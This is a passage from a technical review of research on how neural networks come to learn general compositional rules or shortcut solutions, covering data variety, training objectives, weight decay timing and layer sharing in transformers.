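The outcomes also differ in kind. A rise in error from 5% to 7% could come from many small changes in how a classifier treats images, while a fall from 0.93 to 0.15 suggests that a network has learned another solution. The best time to apply weight decay in one case may not be the best in the other. This matters for proposals to save computing time, such as *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), which looks for the end of the critical period so that compute-intensive training methods can stop there. On the permutation task, stopping weight decay after 5,000 steps would have left networks with the wrong solution.

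*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) shows how a race between two pathways can create a critical period in a network simple enough to analyse. Each pathway is a chain of matrices, and the network adds their outputs. Either pathway can represent the whole task, unlike the second path in Ali's model. For each feature of the data, the pathways' contributions a and b must add up to a target S. Both contributions grow at a rate proportional to the remaining error, S − a − b.

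Suppose S is 10 and pathway A already contributes 9. The remaining error of 1 pushes pathway B a tenth as hard as the original error did. Once A supplies all 10, no error remains to make B grow. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block from epoch 750 to 900 changed almost nothing, because both pathways had already learned their shares. A block between these two periods affected only the features that the network had not yet learned.

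The researchers also permanently removed one feature from the unblocked pathway. After the block ended, the other pathway learned only that feature. This is strong evidence for the central idea in Ali's account, that whatever learns first holds back the alternative by removing the error it would learn from. But the two pathways give the same answers to new inputs, unlike a lookup and a composing circuit.

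Ali found no benefit from applying decay during only part of training in modular addition. A network with constant decay reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums after about 700 steps, while one with decay only from 10% to 60% of the way through training took about 3,500. Both eventually reached nearly 100%. Ali concludes that networks can easily reach only one solution to this task, so the timing of decay can't affect which solution they learn.

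That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Ali tuned the strength of the decay for the constant schedule and did not try applying decay only at the start, the condition that failed with permutations. The experiment shows that delaying decay slows generalisation on modular addition, but not that early decay would be enough. The effect was also absent on SCAN, a benchmark of written commands, but no schedule led the network to compose there.

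### The order in which networks learn the parts

Another way to study the choice is to watch which parts of a task a network learns first. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People usually start with the units and carry to the left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the answer with the units first.

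This seems to be because the higher digits are easier to predict from part of the input. A large first number makes a large total more likely, but the units digit of one number alone gives no information about the units digit of the total.

Knowing whether a column carries narrows down the last digit of its sum. For example, suppose a column has two digits, one of which is 7, and no carry coming in. If the other digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so is the last digit of the sum. But if the column carries, the other digit must be at least 3, so the last digit of the sum must be between 0 and 6. A network that has learned something about the carry from the higher digits therefore has a clue to the lower ones.

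Zhao and colleagues tested whether the networks had to learn the thousands digit before the lower digits by replacing the thousands digit of each answer with a random one. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits. The random digits might have disrupted training in some other way, so the researchers also trained networks on the correct answers without scoring the thousands digit. The error on each of the other digits stayed near 90%, the level of random guessing. In this task, learning one digit made the next one learnable, but in the reverse of the usual order.

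In some tasks, the order was not a simple reversal. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, networks learned from both ends, probably because the last digit of the answer depends on only two input digits. In sorting, they learned to compare several digit positions at about the same time, although a lower digit should matter only when the higher ones are equal. This sometimes led them to mix digits from different numbers. Digits conflict in a pair such as 6589 and 6682, where the hundreds digits give one order and the units digits give the opposite order. Networks made mixing errors in 6.6% of tests with conflicting digits and 3.6% of tests in which the digits agreed.

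A network can also learn one operation first and then reuse it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, 14 + b", with addition modulo 59. The network has to find the value of b and then add it. It learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 steps. The attention pattern that finds a variable's value appeared between steps 5,300 and 5,400, and accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply.

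Exoo and colleagues found that the network used the same addition circuit whether a problem gave the numbers directly or through variables. Just before the final feed-forward layer, "3 + 4" produced almost the same vector as a problem in which variables stood for 3 and 4. The addition circuit, run alone on every pair of numbers, was right 99.94% of the time. The full network also scored 99.4% on pairs of numbers that were never added in its training data, either directly or through variables.

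A mathematical analysis suggests why the second circuit joined the first. In a simplified network that can already add, the error on a problem with a variable pushes attention towards the number assigned to that variable, because passing this number on produces the right answer. The analysis assumes that the addition circuit and the first attention layer are already in place, so it doesn't explain why addition comes first. The detailed study of the circuits covers a single run, although a second run showed the same jumps in accuracy at different times.

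Large language models often learn the parts first too. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of open models from different points in their training. One composite task was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalise it. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task reached 80% accuracy no earlier than its component tasks. In 19 cases it reached that level before one component, and in three it did so before both. The order in which tasks emerged was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

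That similarity largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured each task against the model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. Passing the threshold on a component also doesn't prove that the model uses that component in the composite task. The exceptions may mean that some models learned a composite task directly, or that a component was harder to test in isolation.

Networks can learn to handle new combinations long after they perform well on familiar ones. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025), networks reached high in-distribution accuracy between steps 5,000 and 15,000, but their out-of-distribution accuracy kept improving up to step 35,000. Exoo and colleagues' network kept failing on one variable, in a position that training had left out, until its attention to that variable improved between steps 14,500 and 16,000. If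 they had stopped training at step 14,000, they could easily have concluded that the network had not learned a general way to handle variables. Ali measured accuracy at the last step of fixed-length runs, so some of the networks that failed, especially those with small starting weights, may only have needed more training.

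## How do the training data and objective favour a shortcut or a general rule?

A network can learn a general rule even when a shortcut would give the right answer on every training example, because some training sets make the shortcut harder to learn. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) proved this for a small transformer in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. The transformer has to copy a token, which it can find either by its position or by the token before it. Which method it learns depends on how much the training sequences vary in length.

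### Two ways to copy a token

A special token, the trigger, appears twice in each sequence. The network has to output the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. For example, if the trigger is #, the sequence "k m r # b s d h #" should continue with b.

One method is to find the earlier # and copy the token after it, which works wherever the trigger appears. Researchers call a part of a transformer that does this an induction head.

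The other method uses position alone. In the training data, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number is ℓ, the sequence has T = 2ℓ + 3 tokens and the answer is in the middle, at position ℓ + 2. In the example, ℓ is 3, T is 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network that always copies the middle token therefore scores 100% in training, and so does one that matches the trigger. The two methods give different outputs when the two numbers of filler tokens are unequal. In "k # b m r s d h #", the answer is still b, but the middle token is r.

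Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the gaps with the max-sum ratio. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, then

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

If every sequence has a gap of 10, R is 1. If the gaps 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are equally common, R is (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13 + 1/14), or about 0.24. A lower ratio means more variety, but the ratio also depends on the gap lengths. Five equally common gaps from 1 to 5 give 0.44, because the shortest gap has at least twice the weight of any other.

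### How one training step creates both methods

The transformer in the proof has a single attention layer. The input for each token encodes its position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. All the weights start at zero, so the network at first attends equally to all T positions. Training then takes one large step on the matrix that produces the values and one on the matrix that sets the attention scores.

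After the step on the value matrix, attending to a token makes the network more likely to output that token. The step on the attention matrix then strengthens attention from the last position to the places where the answer can be found. It does this by linking the labels of the last token, which is the trigger at position T, to the labels of the answer, which is at position ℓ + 2 and has the trigger before it. Leaving out mixed terms, this creates two links, each with a strength proportional to 1/T:

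- from position T to position ℓ + 2 (and to ℓ + 3, where the "previous token" label also reveals the answer)
- from a trigger at the last position to any token that has the same trigger before it

The link between positions is the shortcut, and the link between triggers is the induction head. If all the gaps have the same length and there is only one trigger, the two links are equally strong.

When the gaps vary, each length creates its own positional link, such as 9 to 5, 11 to 6 or 13 to 7. Only sequences of that length strengthen it, so its strength is roughly proportional to q_ℓ/ℓ. But sequences of every length strengthen the same matching link, so its strength is proportional to the sum of q_ℓ/ℓ over all lengths. The strongest positional link is therefore about R times as strong as the matching link. With gaps from 10 to 14, the matching link is about four times as strong as any positional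 one.

More trigger types weaken the matching method. If there are m possible triggers, each needs its own matching link, which gets only 1/m of the examples. The positional links stay the same because they don't depend on which trigger appears.

The theorem gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/m, but not their exact values. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network answers correctly for every combination of gaps that fits within the maximum length. If R is above the upper threshold, the network fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. If both thresholds were exactly 1/m, five gap lengths starting at 10 would be enough for four triggers but not for five.

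In this task, the shortcut fits all the training data, however varied the gaps are. Variety favours the general rule because it divides the training signal for the shortcut among many links, while the signal for the general rule accumulates in one place.

Longer gaps also lower R, but training on them takes more compute. Kawata and colleagues calculated which mixture of gaps brings R down to 1/m with the least compute, assuming that compute grows with the square of the gap. The mixture uses gaps from 1 to m, each with a share proportional to its length. For four triggers, the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. But the proof of the theorem assumes gaps of at least 4, so it does not strictly cover this mixture.

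### How far the theorem reaches

Kawata and colleagues tested the prediction by training one-layer networks on different ranges of gaps between 3 and 15. Accuracy on unequal gaps rose as the range widened, and with more triggers, the networks needed a wider range. Many of the errors were those the shortcut would cause, with the networks copying the middle token or the token at the position where the answer appears in the shortest training sequences.

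The proof's setup makes the matching method easier to learn than usual. A transformer usually needs two layers for an induction head, because one layer must first add information to each token's representation about what came before it. In the proof, the input already includes that information. An ordinary network would have to learn this step to use the matching method, but not to use the positional shortcut. The proof also starts all the weights at zero and trains each matrix for a single step, so it doesn't cover the effect of the initialisation scale or later competition between the two methods.

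The researchers therefore also trained three-layer transformers in the usual way, without the previous-token labels. More varied gaps again led to better accuracy on unequal gaps, though the change was less sharp. The researchers stopped each run once in-distribution accuracy passed 90%, so the experiment does not show whether longer training would have replaced the shortcut.

### Hiding the intermediate state

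The training objective, which specifies what the network must predict and from what input, can change which solution the network learns even if the data stay the same. Detkov and Thomson (2026) showed this in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* with artificial worlds of 1,024 states, where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. In one world, action C always has the same effect as A followed by B. They left 10% of C's transitions out of training, but a network could work them out by applying A and then B.

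The transformers were trained on two-action paths, each leading from a state s₀ through s₁ to s₂. Both objectives require the transformer to predict s₁ and s₂, but only next-state training includes s₁ in the input when the transformer predicts s₂.

| Objective | Input for predicting s₂ | Accuracy on held-out transitions | Accuracy without helpful paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state | s₀, first action, s₁, second action | 0% | 0% |
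| Compositional | s₀, first action, second action | 92% | 50% |

In next-state training, s₁ and the second action determine s₂. The network can ignore everything earlier and memorise each transition as a separate fact, and the loss doesn't depend on whether it has learned that C equals A followed by B. In compositional training, the network has to compute the effect of the first action itself. It could still memorise the result of each pair of actions, but with the three actions A, B and C, this would take nine tables of 1,024 entries each instead of three tables.

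The "helpful paths" in the last column start at the same state as a held-out transition of C and apply A and then B, which leads to the missing answer. A network trained with the compositional objective has already seen where A followed by B leads from that state, and only has to learn that C means the same thing. When Detkov and Thomson removed these paths, the network also had to combine A and B from a state where it had never seen them combined. It reached 50% accuracy, averaged over five seeds, which is far above the chance level of about 0.1%. This result is better evidence of composing than the 92%.

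The compositional objective worked only with enough data about the rule. Accuracy with it was 2% when training included 31 of C's 1,024 transitions, 24% with 256, 62% with 512 and 93% with 922. Next-state training failed however much of this data was included.

Across several worlds and architectures, 64% of the wrong answers after next-state training were the state that a different action would have reached from the same starting state. The networks answered as if the two actions were identical, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state. After compositional training, 36% of the wrong answers were of this kind.

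Hiding the intermediate state did not help with every rule. No network learned that repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the starting state, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the full loop. Networks also had trouble when one missing transition depended on another. In a world where the order of actions did not matter, networks trained on two-action paths recovered 95% of the missing transitions that followed directly from the training data, 49% of those that required working out one other missing transition first, and 15% of those that required a further round of inference. Training on four-action paths raised the 49% to 95%.

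Detkov and Thomson found a similar effect when they fine-tuned language models on facts about renamed people. Some models were trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the middle person. The second group answered held-out questions about grandparents with 73% accuracy, while the first did little better than guessing. Because the training sentences included helpful paths such as "parent's parent", the models may mostly have learned that this is what "grandparent" means.

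### How much evidence does a new combination need?

A network may be able to answer a new combination by learning which parts of the input are interchangeable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In their basic task, one operation combines the first two of three input tokens into an intermediate value, and another combines that value with the third token.

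Suppose that in training the inputs (a, b, e) and (c, d, e) both give 7. This suggests that (a, b) and (c, d) lead to the same intermediate value. If (a, b, g) gives 4, the network can use this equivalence to output 4 for the unseen input (c, d, g) too. Chang and colleagues call two such fragments functionally equivalent if they give the same answer in at least k shared contexts and never give different ones. The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from the training examples by exchanging equivalent fragments. According to the coverage principle, we can't expect a learner that relies only on such exchanges to answer correctly outside this set.

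To rule out other ways of generalising, the researchers filled the tables for both operations with random answers. They trained GPT-2 models on part of each table and tested them on new combinations of entries they had seen in training. With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to give every test input at least one supporting context. But one context is weak evidence, because two unrelated fragments agree in it by chance about 1 time in 50. A model trained on 10,000 examples was more accurate, and improved sooner, on test inputs with more supporting contexts. Accuracy on all the test combinations jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the possible combinations.

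Chang and colleagues also proved how the amount of data must grow. For n possible tokens, a learner that requires k supporting contexts needs about n^c examples, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured value was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. The network therefore needs more examples but a smaller share of all the combinations.

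Coverage does not guarantee that a network will compose, as the earlier arithmetic task shows. In the version that held out both orders of the anchors 3 (−2) and 4 (−8), key 50 with anchor 3 and key 43 with anchor 1 both lead to 48. Leaving aside the random filler numbers, these two fragments give equal answers in training whenever the next anchor is 1, 2 or 3. Key 43 followed by anchors 1 and 4 gives 40, so exchanging the fragments gives the correct answer, 40, for the held-out input of key 50 followed by anchors 3 and 4. Networks with large starting weights still got the held-out pairs wrong, even though the training data contained this evidence.

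The evidence is harder to use when the second token also affects the second operation directly. In that case, (a, b) and (c, d) can give different final answers even when they lead to the same intermediate value. The model trained on this task formed a separate code for the intermediate value for each second token. It reached 96% accuracy only after 36,000 passes through a training set that contained most of the possible combinations, and it still had no shared code.

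Training a model to output the intermediate values greatly reduced the data it needed. For a task with three operations, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the data needed by about 3.4 instead of 6. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Detkov and Thomson's result, because the tests were different. Chang and colleagues let the model write down each intermediate value and use it for the next step. In Detkov and Thomson's test, a network had to give the result of C in a single step, and next-state training had never required it to combine two actions without seeing the state between them.

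### More data or more varied data?

In these random-table experiments, a larger training set also contained more combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separates the number of examples from the number of combinations, using image classifiers trained to recognise two properties at once, such as a digit and its colour. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 percentage points lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

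That test was especially hard because each of the three values of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a classifier can predict both labels from the colour alone, and more images of red 3s can't correct this. The result shows that more data can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't rule out that more data helps in other cases.

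Training on a larger share of the combinations greatly improved accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was no better than chance when training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, 60 to 80% when it covered between a quarter and three quarters, and over 90% on most datasets above that. Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the test combinations, so these figures are optimistic.

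In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in image generators. Models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than those trained on few combinations with many images of each. Like the earlier examples of red circles and triangles, these tasks do not involve applying operations in order.

Variety also helps in sequential tasks, and a few well-chosen examples can provide a lot of it. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) used instructions with three parts. With the number of training tasks fixed, robots generally did better on a new instruction if they had seen more of its pairs of parts together. The study also built a set of 16 tasks in which every possible pair appears exactly once. With four options for each part, there are 64 possible instructions,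 so the set contains a quarter of them.

In language tasks, the kind of variety in the training data also matters. Moisio and colleagues measured variety by counting grammatical constructions rather than word combinations. "A cat" and "the mice" use the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" uses another. In one test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training, and the network had to interpret them as subjects. Adding other kinds of noun phrase to the training data improved its accuracy. Earlier studies had concluded that transformers generalise less well to new structures than to new words, but Moisio and colleagues found that variety helped equally with both. They suggest that the earlier result arose because the datasets contained many words but few structures.

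In theory, a learner can generalise after training on very few of the possible combinations. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks with T steps and D options at each step, which gives Dᵀ possible tasks. It proves that a suitable learner can generalise to all of them from about D ln(100DT) random training tasks. For ten options and five steps, that is 86 tasks out of 100,000, roughly the number needed to be 99% sure that every option has appeared at every step. The theorem proves only that such a learner exists, not that training a transformer by gradient descent will produce one.

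Training on every operation may also not be enough if some operations never appear together. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks from a set of modules, each a matrix of weights. They added a few of these matrices together to make a small network, then trained another network to imitate it. The trained network did worse on new combinations if the training data split the modules into groups that never mixed, or if some modules were rare. Making a few modules especially common did no harm. Pruthi and colleagues use a related term, "module coverage", for the operations and positions that appear in training, which can affect how fair a benchmark is.

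### Does a larger network help?

Redhardt and colleagues found that, given enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new combinations, even though they have more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

A network can provably imitate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 roughly doubles the neurons needed, but raises the number of possible sets of three modules from 560 to 4,960. However, the proof does not show that training will find this general solution, and these tasks add modules together instead of applying them in sequence.

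Other studies of network size have had mixed results. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also reports that compositional reasoning improved consistently with size, but *COGITAO* (2025) found no noticeable improvement on unseen combinations in visual reasoning tasks when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, increasing the size of GPT-2 from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not change how quickly the amount of data needed grew with the number of tokens. Detkov and Thomson enlarged their networks from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, but next-state training still failed in a world where two actions undid each other.

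One possible explanation is that a larger network helps when a small one lacks the capacity for the general solution, but cannot make up for training data that lack evidence for that solution or for an objective that never requires composing. The studies used different tasks and architectures, so they do not test this explanation directly.

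## Does reusing the same layers favour step-by-step solutions?

Each layer of a network normally has its own weights, so it can perform a different computation from the others. Some transformers instead pass their data through the same layers several times. We might expect such a network to learn one step of a task and repeat it. An ordinary transformer has less need to work step by step, because it can often process a long sequence with far fewer layers than the sequence has operations.

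### How a shallow network can skip steps

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this question with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on that symbol and its current state.

A lamp with a button is a simple example. The symbol 1 switches the lamp to its other state, and 0 leaves it alone. Suppose the lamp is off and the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. After each symbol in turn, the lamp is on, on, off, on, on, off, off and on. A network that processed one symbol per layer would need eight layers.

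But composition is associative, meaning that (h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f). A network can therefore combine neighbouring operations before it knows the state of the lamp.

| Round | Operations that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | switch, leave, switch, switch, leave, switch, leave, switch |
| 1 | switch, leave, switch, switch |
| 2 | switch, leave |
| 3 | switch |

The eight operations amount to a single switch, so the lamp ends up on. This tree of combinations takes three rounds, and doubling the length of the input adds one more, so a thousand operations take ten. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length. The method keeps the operations in order, so it also works for permutations.

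The lamp has an even shallower solution, which needs only one layer. The input contains five 1s, an odd number, so the lamp must have changed state overall. Attention can add up the 1s, and the feed-forward network can then work out whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length if the automaton breaks down into counters and resettable memory cells. The permutations of five items don't break down in this way. A network of reasonable size can't handle them at every input length with a fixed number of layers, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same.

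Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts because they use fewer layers than steps, but a shortcut can still be correct. The tree combines every operation and gives the right answer at any length if the network has enough layers. A trained network can still fail on longer inputs, either because it runs out of layers or has learned only part of the method.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% in-distribution accuracy. On the lamp task, however, accuracy fell when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. The networks had probably learned to count the 1s but classified totals correctly as odd or even only if those totals were common in training. If half the symbols are 1s on average, only about one sequence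 in a thousand contains more than 65 of them.

Recurrent networks, which update a single state as they read each symbol, stayed accurate in these tests, as did transformers that wrote out every intermediate state and attended mainly to recent symbols. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found that transformers learned a separate solution for each sequence length, so training on one length did little to improve performance at others and sometimes worsened it. In recurrent networks, what was learned at one length improved performance at others.

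*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) also gives direct evidence that ordinary transformers learn the tree. Li and colleagues trained language models to work out the order of objects after a series of permutations. They changed the first permutation, then restored the network's original activity for the first part of the sequence, one layer at a time, to see when the original answer came back. The part they had to restore grew exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the network used a tree, rather than by one position per layer, as expected if it worked step by step. Some models first computed whether the overall permutation was even or odd and used a tree for the rest, which sometimes made them less reliable on long sequences. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step computation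 in any of the models.

### Chains of shuffled equations

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, compared separate and reused layers on a task of their own, Learning Equality and Group Operations, or LEGO. The network receives a shuffled list of equations and has to find the value of every variable. For example, in

c = +b; a = +1; d = −c; b = −a

the value of a is 1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1. A person would start with a and follow the chain, which is a loop with one equation per step.

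They used two language models, BERT (2018) and ALBERT (2019). BERT has separate weights in each of its 12 layers, while ALBERT applies one layer's weights 12 times. Each chain had 12 variables, but training scored only the first six. Both models learned those six, but BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth, and better than chance on the ninth.

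Zhang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read each variable's value from the activity in each layer. If a network resolves one equation per layer, the number of readable values should rise steadily from layer to layer. ALBERT came closer to this pattern than BERT did, but other results are evidence against a strict loop of one equation per layer. Twelve-layer models did well even when training scored 14 variables, more than they could resolve at that rate. The minimum number of layers needed also seemed to grow more slowly than the length of the chain.

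Reusing layers did not stop ALBERT from learning a shortcut. The last variable in a chain is the only one that appears just once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. In the example above, the last variable is d and there are two minus signs, so d is 1. When training scored all 12 variables, both models learned the last one before most of the others, probably by counting signs. Their accuracy on it later dropped, then rose along with their accuracy on the others, which suggests that they replaced the shortcut with a more general method.

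The shortcut did more harm when training scored only the first five variables and the last. Both models then did worse on the unscored variables than models trained on the first five alone, despite receiving more information.

### Learning related tasks in turn

In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) used LEGO to test whether a method learned on one task helps with the next. Their variables stood for the six symmetries of a triangle, which are three rotations (including no rotation) and three reflections. Each of the three tasks used two of these values and two operations, one that switched between the values and one that changed nothing. The tasks therefore had the same structure as the lamp but used different symbols.

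BERT and ALBERT trained on the tasks one at a time, for 100 epochs each, without going back to earlier ones. The training chains had four variables and the test chains had up to six. On the first task, both models reached 100% accuracy on the fourth variable. ALBERT also did well on the fifth and sixth, but BERT scored about 50% on those, which is chance.

Redman and colleagues varied the size of the models. With enough attention heads, BERT learned chains of the trained length with as few as two layers. The first equation in such a chain gives its variable's value directly, which leaves three variables to resolve, and two layers are too few to resolve them one at a time. ALBERT needed at least four layers to learn the trained length and at least six to be nearly perfect on the fifth variable. BERT generally failed on the fifth variable whatever its size, so its failure was not simply due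 to having too few or too many layers.

ALBERT learned the second task faster than the first, as long as it had at least four layers. In BERT this benefit was weaker and did not clearly depend on size. One of the four runs of the 12-layer BERT never learned the later tasks.

Both models forgot the earlier tasks, with accuracy falling to nearly 0%. Guessing between a task's two values would score 50%, so the models were probably answering with values from the new task. Mixing in as little as 1% of the earlier training data almost entirely prevented the forgetting, without slowing the learning of new tasks. This suggests that the models had mostly forgotten which values to use rather than how to follow a chain.

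To see how the two models reached their answers, Redman and colleagues looked at attention in smaller versions with six layers and one head per layer. In ALBERT, each equation attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as a loop would require, and this pattern strengthened after the second task. In the later layers of BERT, every equation attended to the same token in the first equation.

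ALBERT's attention pattern fits its success on longer chains. BERT's is harder to interpret, since a head might attend to one fixed token when it has no useful information to add. Redman and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention changes the answers, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that ALBERT runs a loop.

### When an early shortcut becomes entrenched

Redman and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the small models had to combine what they had learned in separate tasks. The three tasks shared a value, and the test chains crossed from one task to another. After training on the tasks one after another, ALBERT scored about 35% on the fifth variable, a little better than chance. Mixing in data from earlier tasks raised this to nearly 60%, but an ALBERT trained on the crossing chains from the start reached 85%. BERT showed a similar pattern.

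The researchers then changed the training so that each new stage combined the new task with the earlier ones in the same chains. By the last stage, the models were training on the full range of crossing chains. ALBERT then did about as well as if it had trained on them from the start, but BERT did not.

BERT learned more from the same chains when it started with them, so its earlier training must have held it back. Redman and colleagues conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched. A longer final stage might have closed the gap. The counting shortcut in the original LEGO experiments also shows that a network can abandon an early solution if training keeps exposing its errors.

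Gu and Shi (2025) distinguish forgetting, where a network loses an old skill, from this kind of rigidity, where it has trouble learning a new skill because it keeps relying on features that worked before. BERT seems to have had both problems, since it forgot the old answers but kept the method that produced them.

These results come from only four runs per setting. The tasks are very small, and the input contains every link in a chain, unlike tasks where looped transformers chain memorised facts. BERT and ALBERT are old models that read the whole input at once, while most current language models predict one token after another. The results show that entrenchment can happen, but not how common it is in larger models.

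### Does reuse cause the preference or remove its rivals?

Copying the shared weights into each layer turns any network with shared layers into an equivalent one with separate layers. So at a given width and depth, sharing adds no solutions and only removes those that need different weights in different layers, including those that recode the intermediate value differently at each step.

The LEGO experiments support this view. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT did much better on long chains when it started from weights learned from ordinary text. They got most of the same benefit by starting from random weights and first training some attention heads, on meaningless sequences, to link each token to identical and nearby tokens. Separate layers can therefore hold a solution that works on longer chains, but training seldom finds it from ordinary random weights.

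Sharing also gives a network fewer weights, which could by itself favour simpler solutions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues made BERT's layers narrower until it had about as many weights as ALBERT. This BERT failed to learn even chains of the length it was trained on. Redman and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of weights doesn't explain ALBERT's advantage. But the narrow layers may have been too small for the task, in which case the test is weak evidence about the effect of sharing.

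Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, varied the amount of sharing more gradually. Their networks always applied 12 layers, but these used between one and 12 different sets of weights. The task was to combine permutations, either the 24 permutations of four items (S4) or the 60 even permutations of five items (A5). The networks trained on sequences of up to 32 permutations. The table shows their accuracy on sequences of 64, averaged over three seeds.

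| Sets of weights | S4, same width | S4, same number of weights | A5, same width | A5, same number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all layers shared) | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | 23% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| 12 (none shared) | 26% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

Networks without sharing did worst when all the networks had the same number of weights, but slightly better than fully shared ones when they had the same width. The researchers conclude that sharing is an important bias and not just a way to save weights. But networks with two sets of weights did better than those with one in every column, so the results support some sharing but not a single repeated layer. The results also measure only accuracy, which does not show whether a network worked step by step.

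In other experiments from the same study, fully shared networks that learned the task solved the sequence from left to right, a fixed number of positions per loop. They did this even with position embeddings, which would have helped them use a tree. Sharing had not ruled out a tree, since a tree can in principle run in a loop. Together with Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary transformers learn trees on similar tasks, this suggests that sharing affects which solution training finds, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

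*What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) proposes that looped networks do better because they keep refining their solution after accuracy stops rising, while ordinary ones get stuck in a flat region of the loss.

Networks trained with fewer loops also solved more positions per loop. Those with one loop per permutation solved one position per loop, those with half as many loops solved two, and those with a quarter as many solved four. Only 8 of 22 networks learned A5 from random weights, but all four that started from a network trained with more loops learned it. These four kept the left-to-right method and doubled its speed. An early solution can therefore help later learning if it is general enough.

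In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) encouraged networks to learn a repeatable step by making the number of loops depend on the length of the input. The same layers therefore had to produce the answer after many different numbers of loops. The trained networks could copy, add and determine whether a count was odd or even on longer inputs than those in training.

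Without such pressure, each loop need not do the same thing. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trained networks to follow eight links in a graph using eight loops, and scored only the final answer. The same network moved about one link per loop on some walks and about two on others. The paper also trained five pairs of networks, each pair from identical starting weights. One network in each pair had to give the right position after every loop, and the other only at the end. When a ninth loop was added, the networks trained on every position moved on by another link, while those trained only on the final answer stayed there. Both kinds reused their layers in every loop, so the difference came from the training objective.

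Success on longer inputs does not prove that a looped network follows every step either. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped networks to repeatedly multiply a number and add 1 in modular arithmetic. Some of these steps discard information. With a modulus of 10, for example, multiplying by 5 and adding 1 gives 1 for every even number and 6 for every odd one, so a network can compute the result from the previous value's parity alone.

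With a modulus of 50, networks gave correct answers on longer sequences even though the researchers found only weak traces of the early intermediate values. With a prime modulus, this kind of shortcut isn't available, and most of the tested networks failed on longer sequences.

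## Why do transformers compose some memorised facts and not others?

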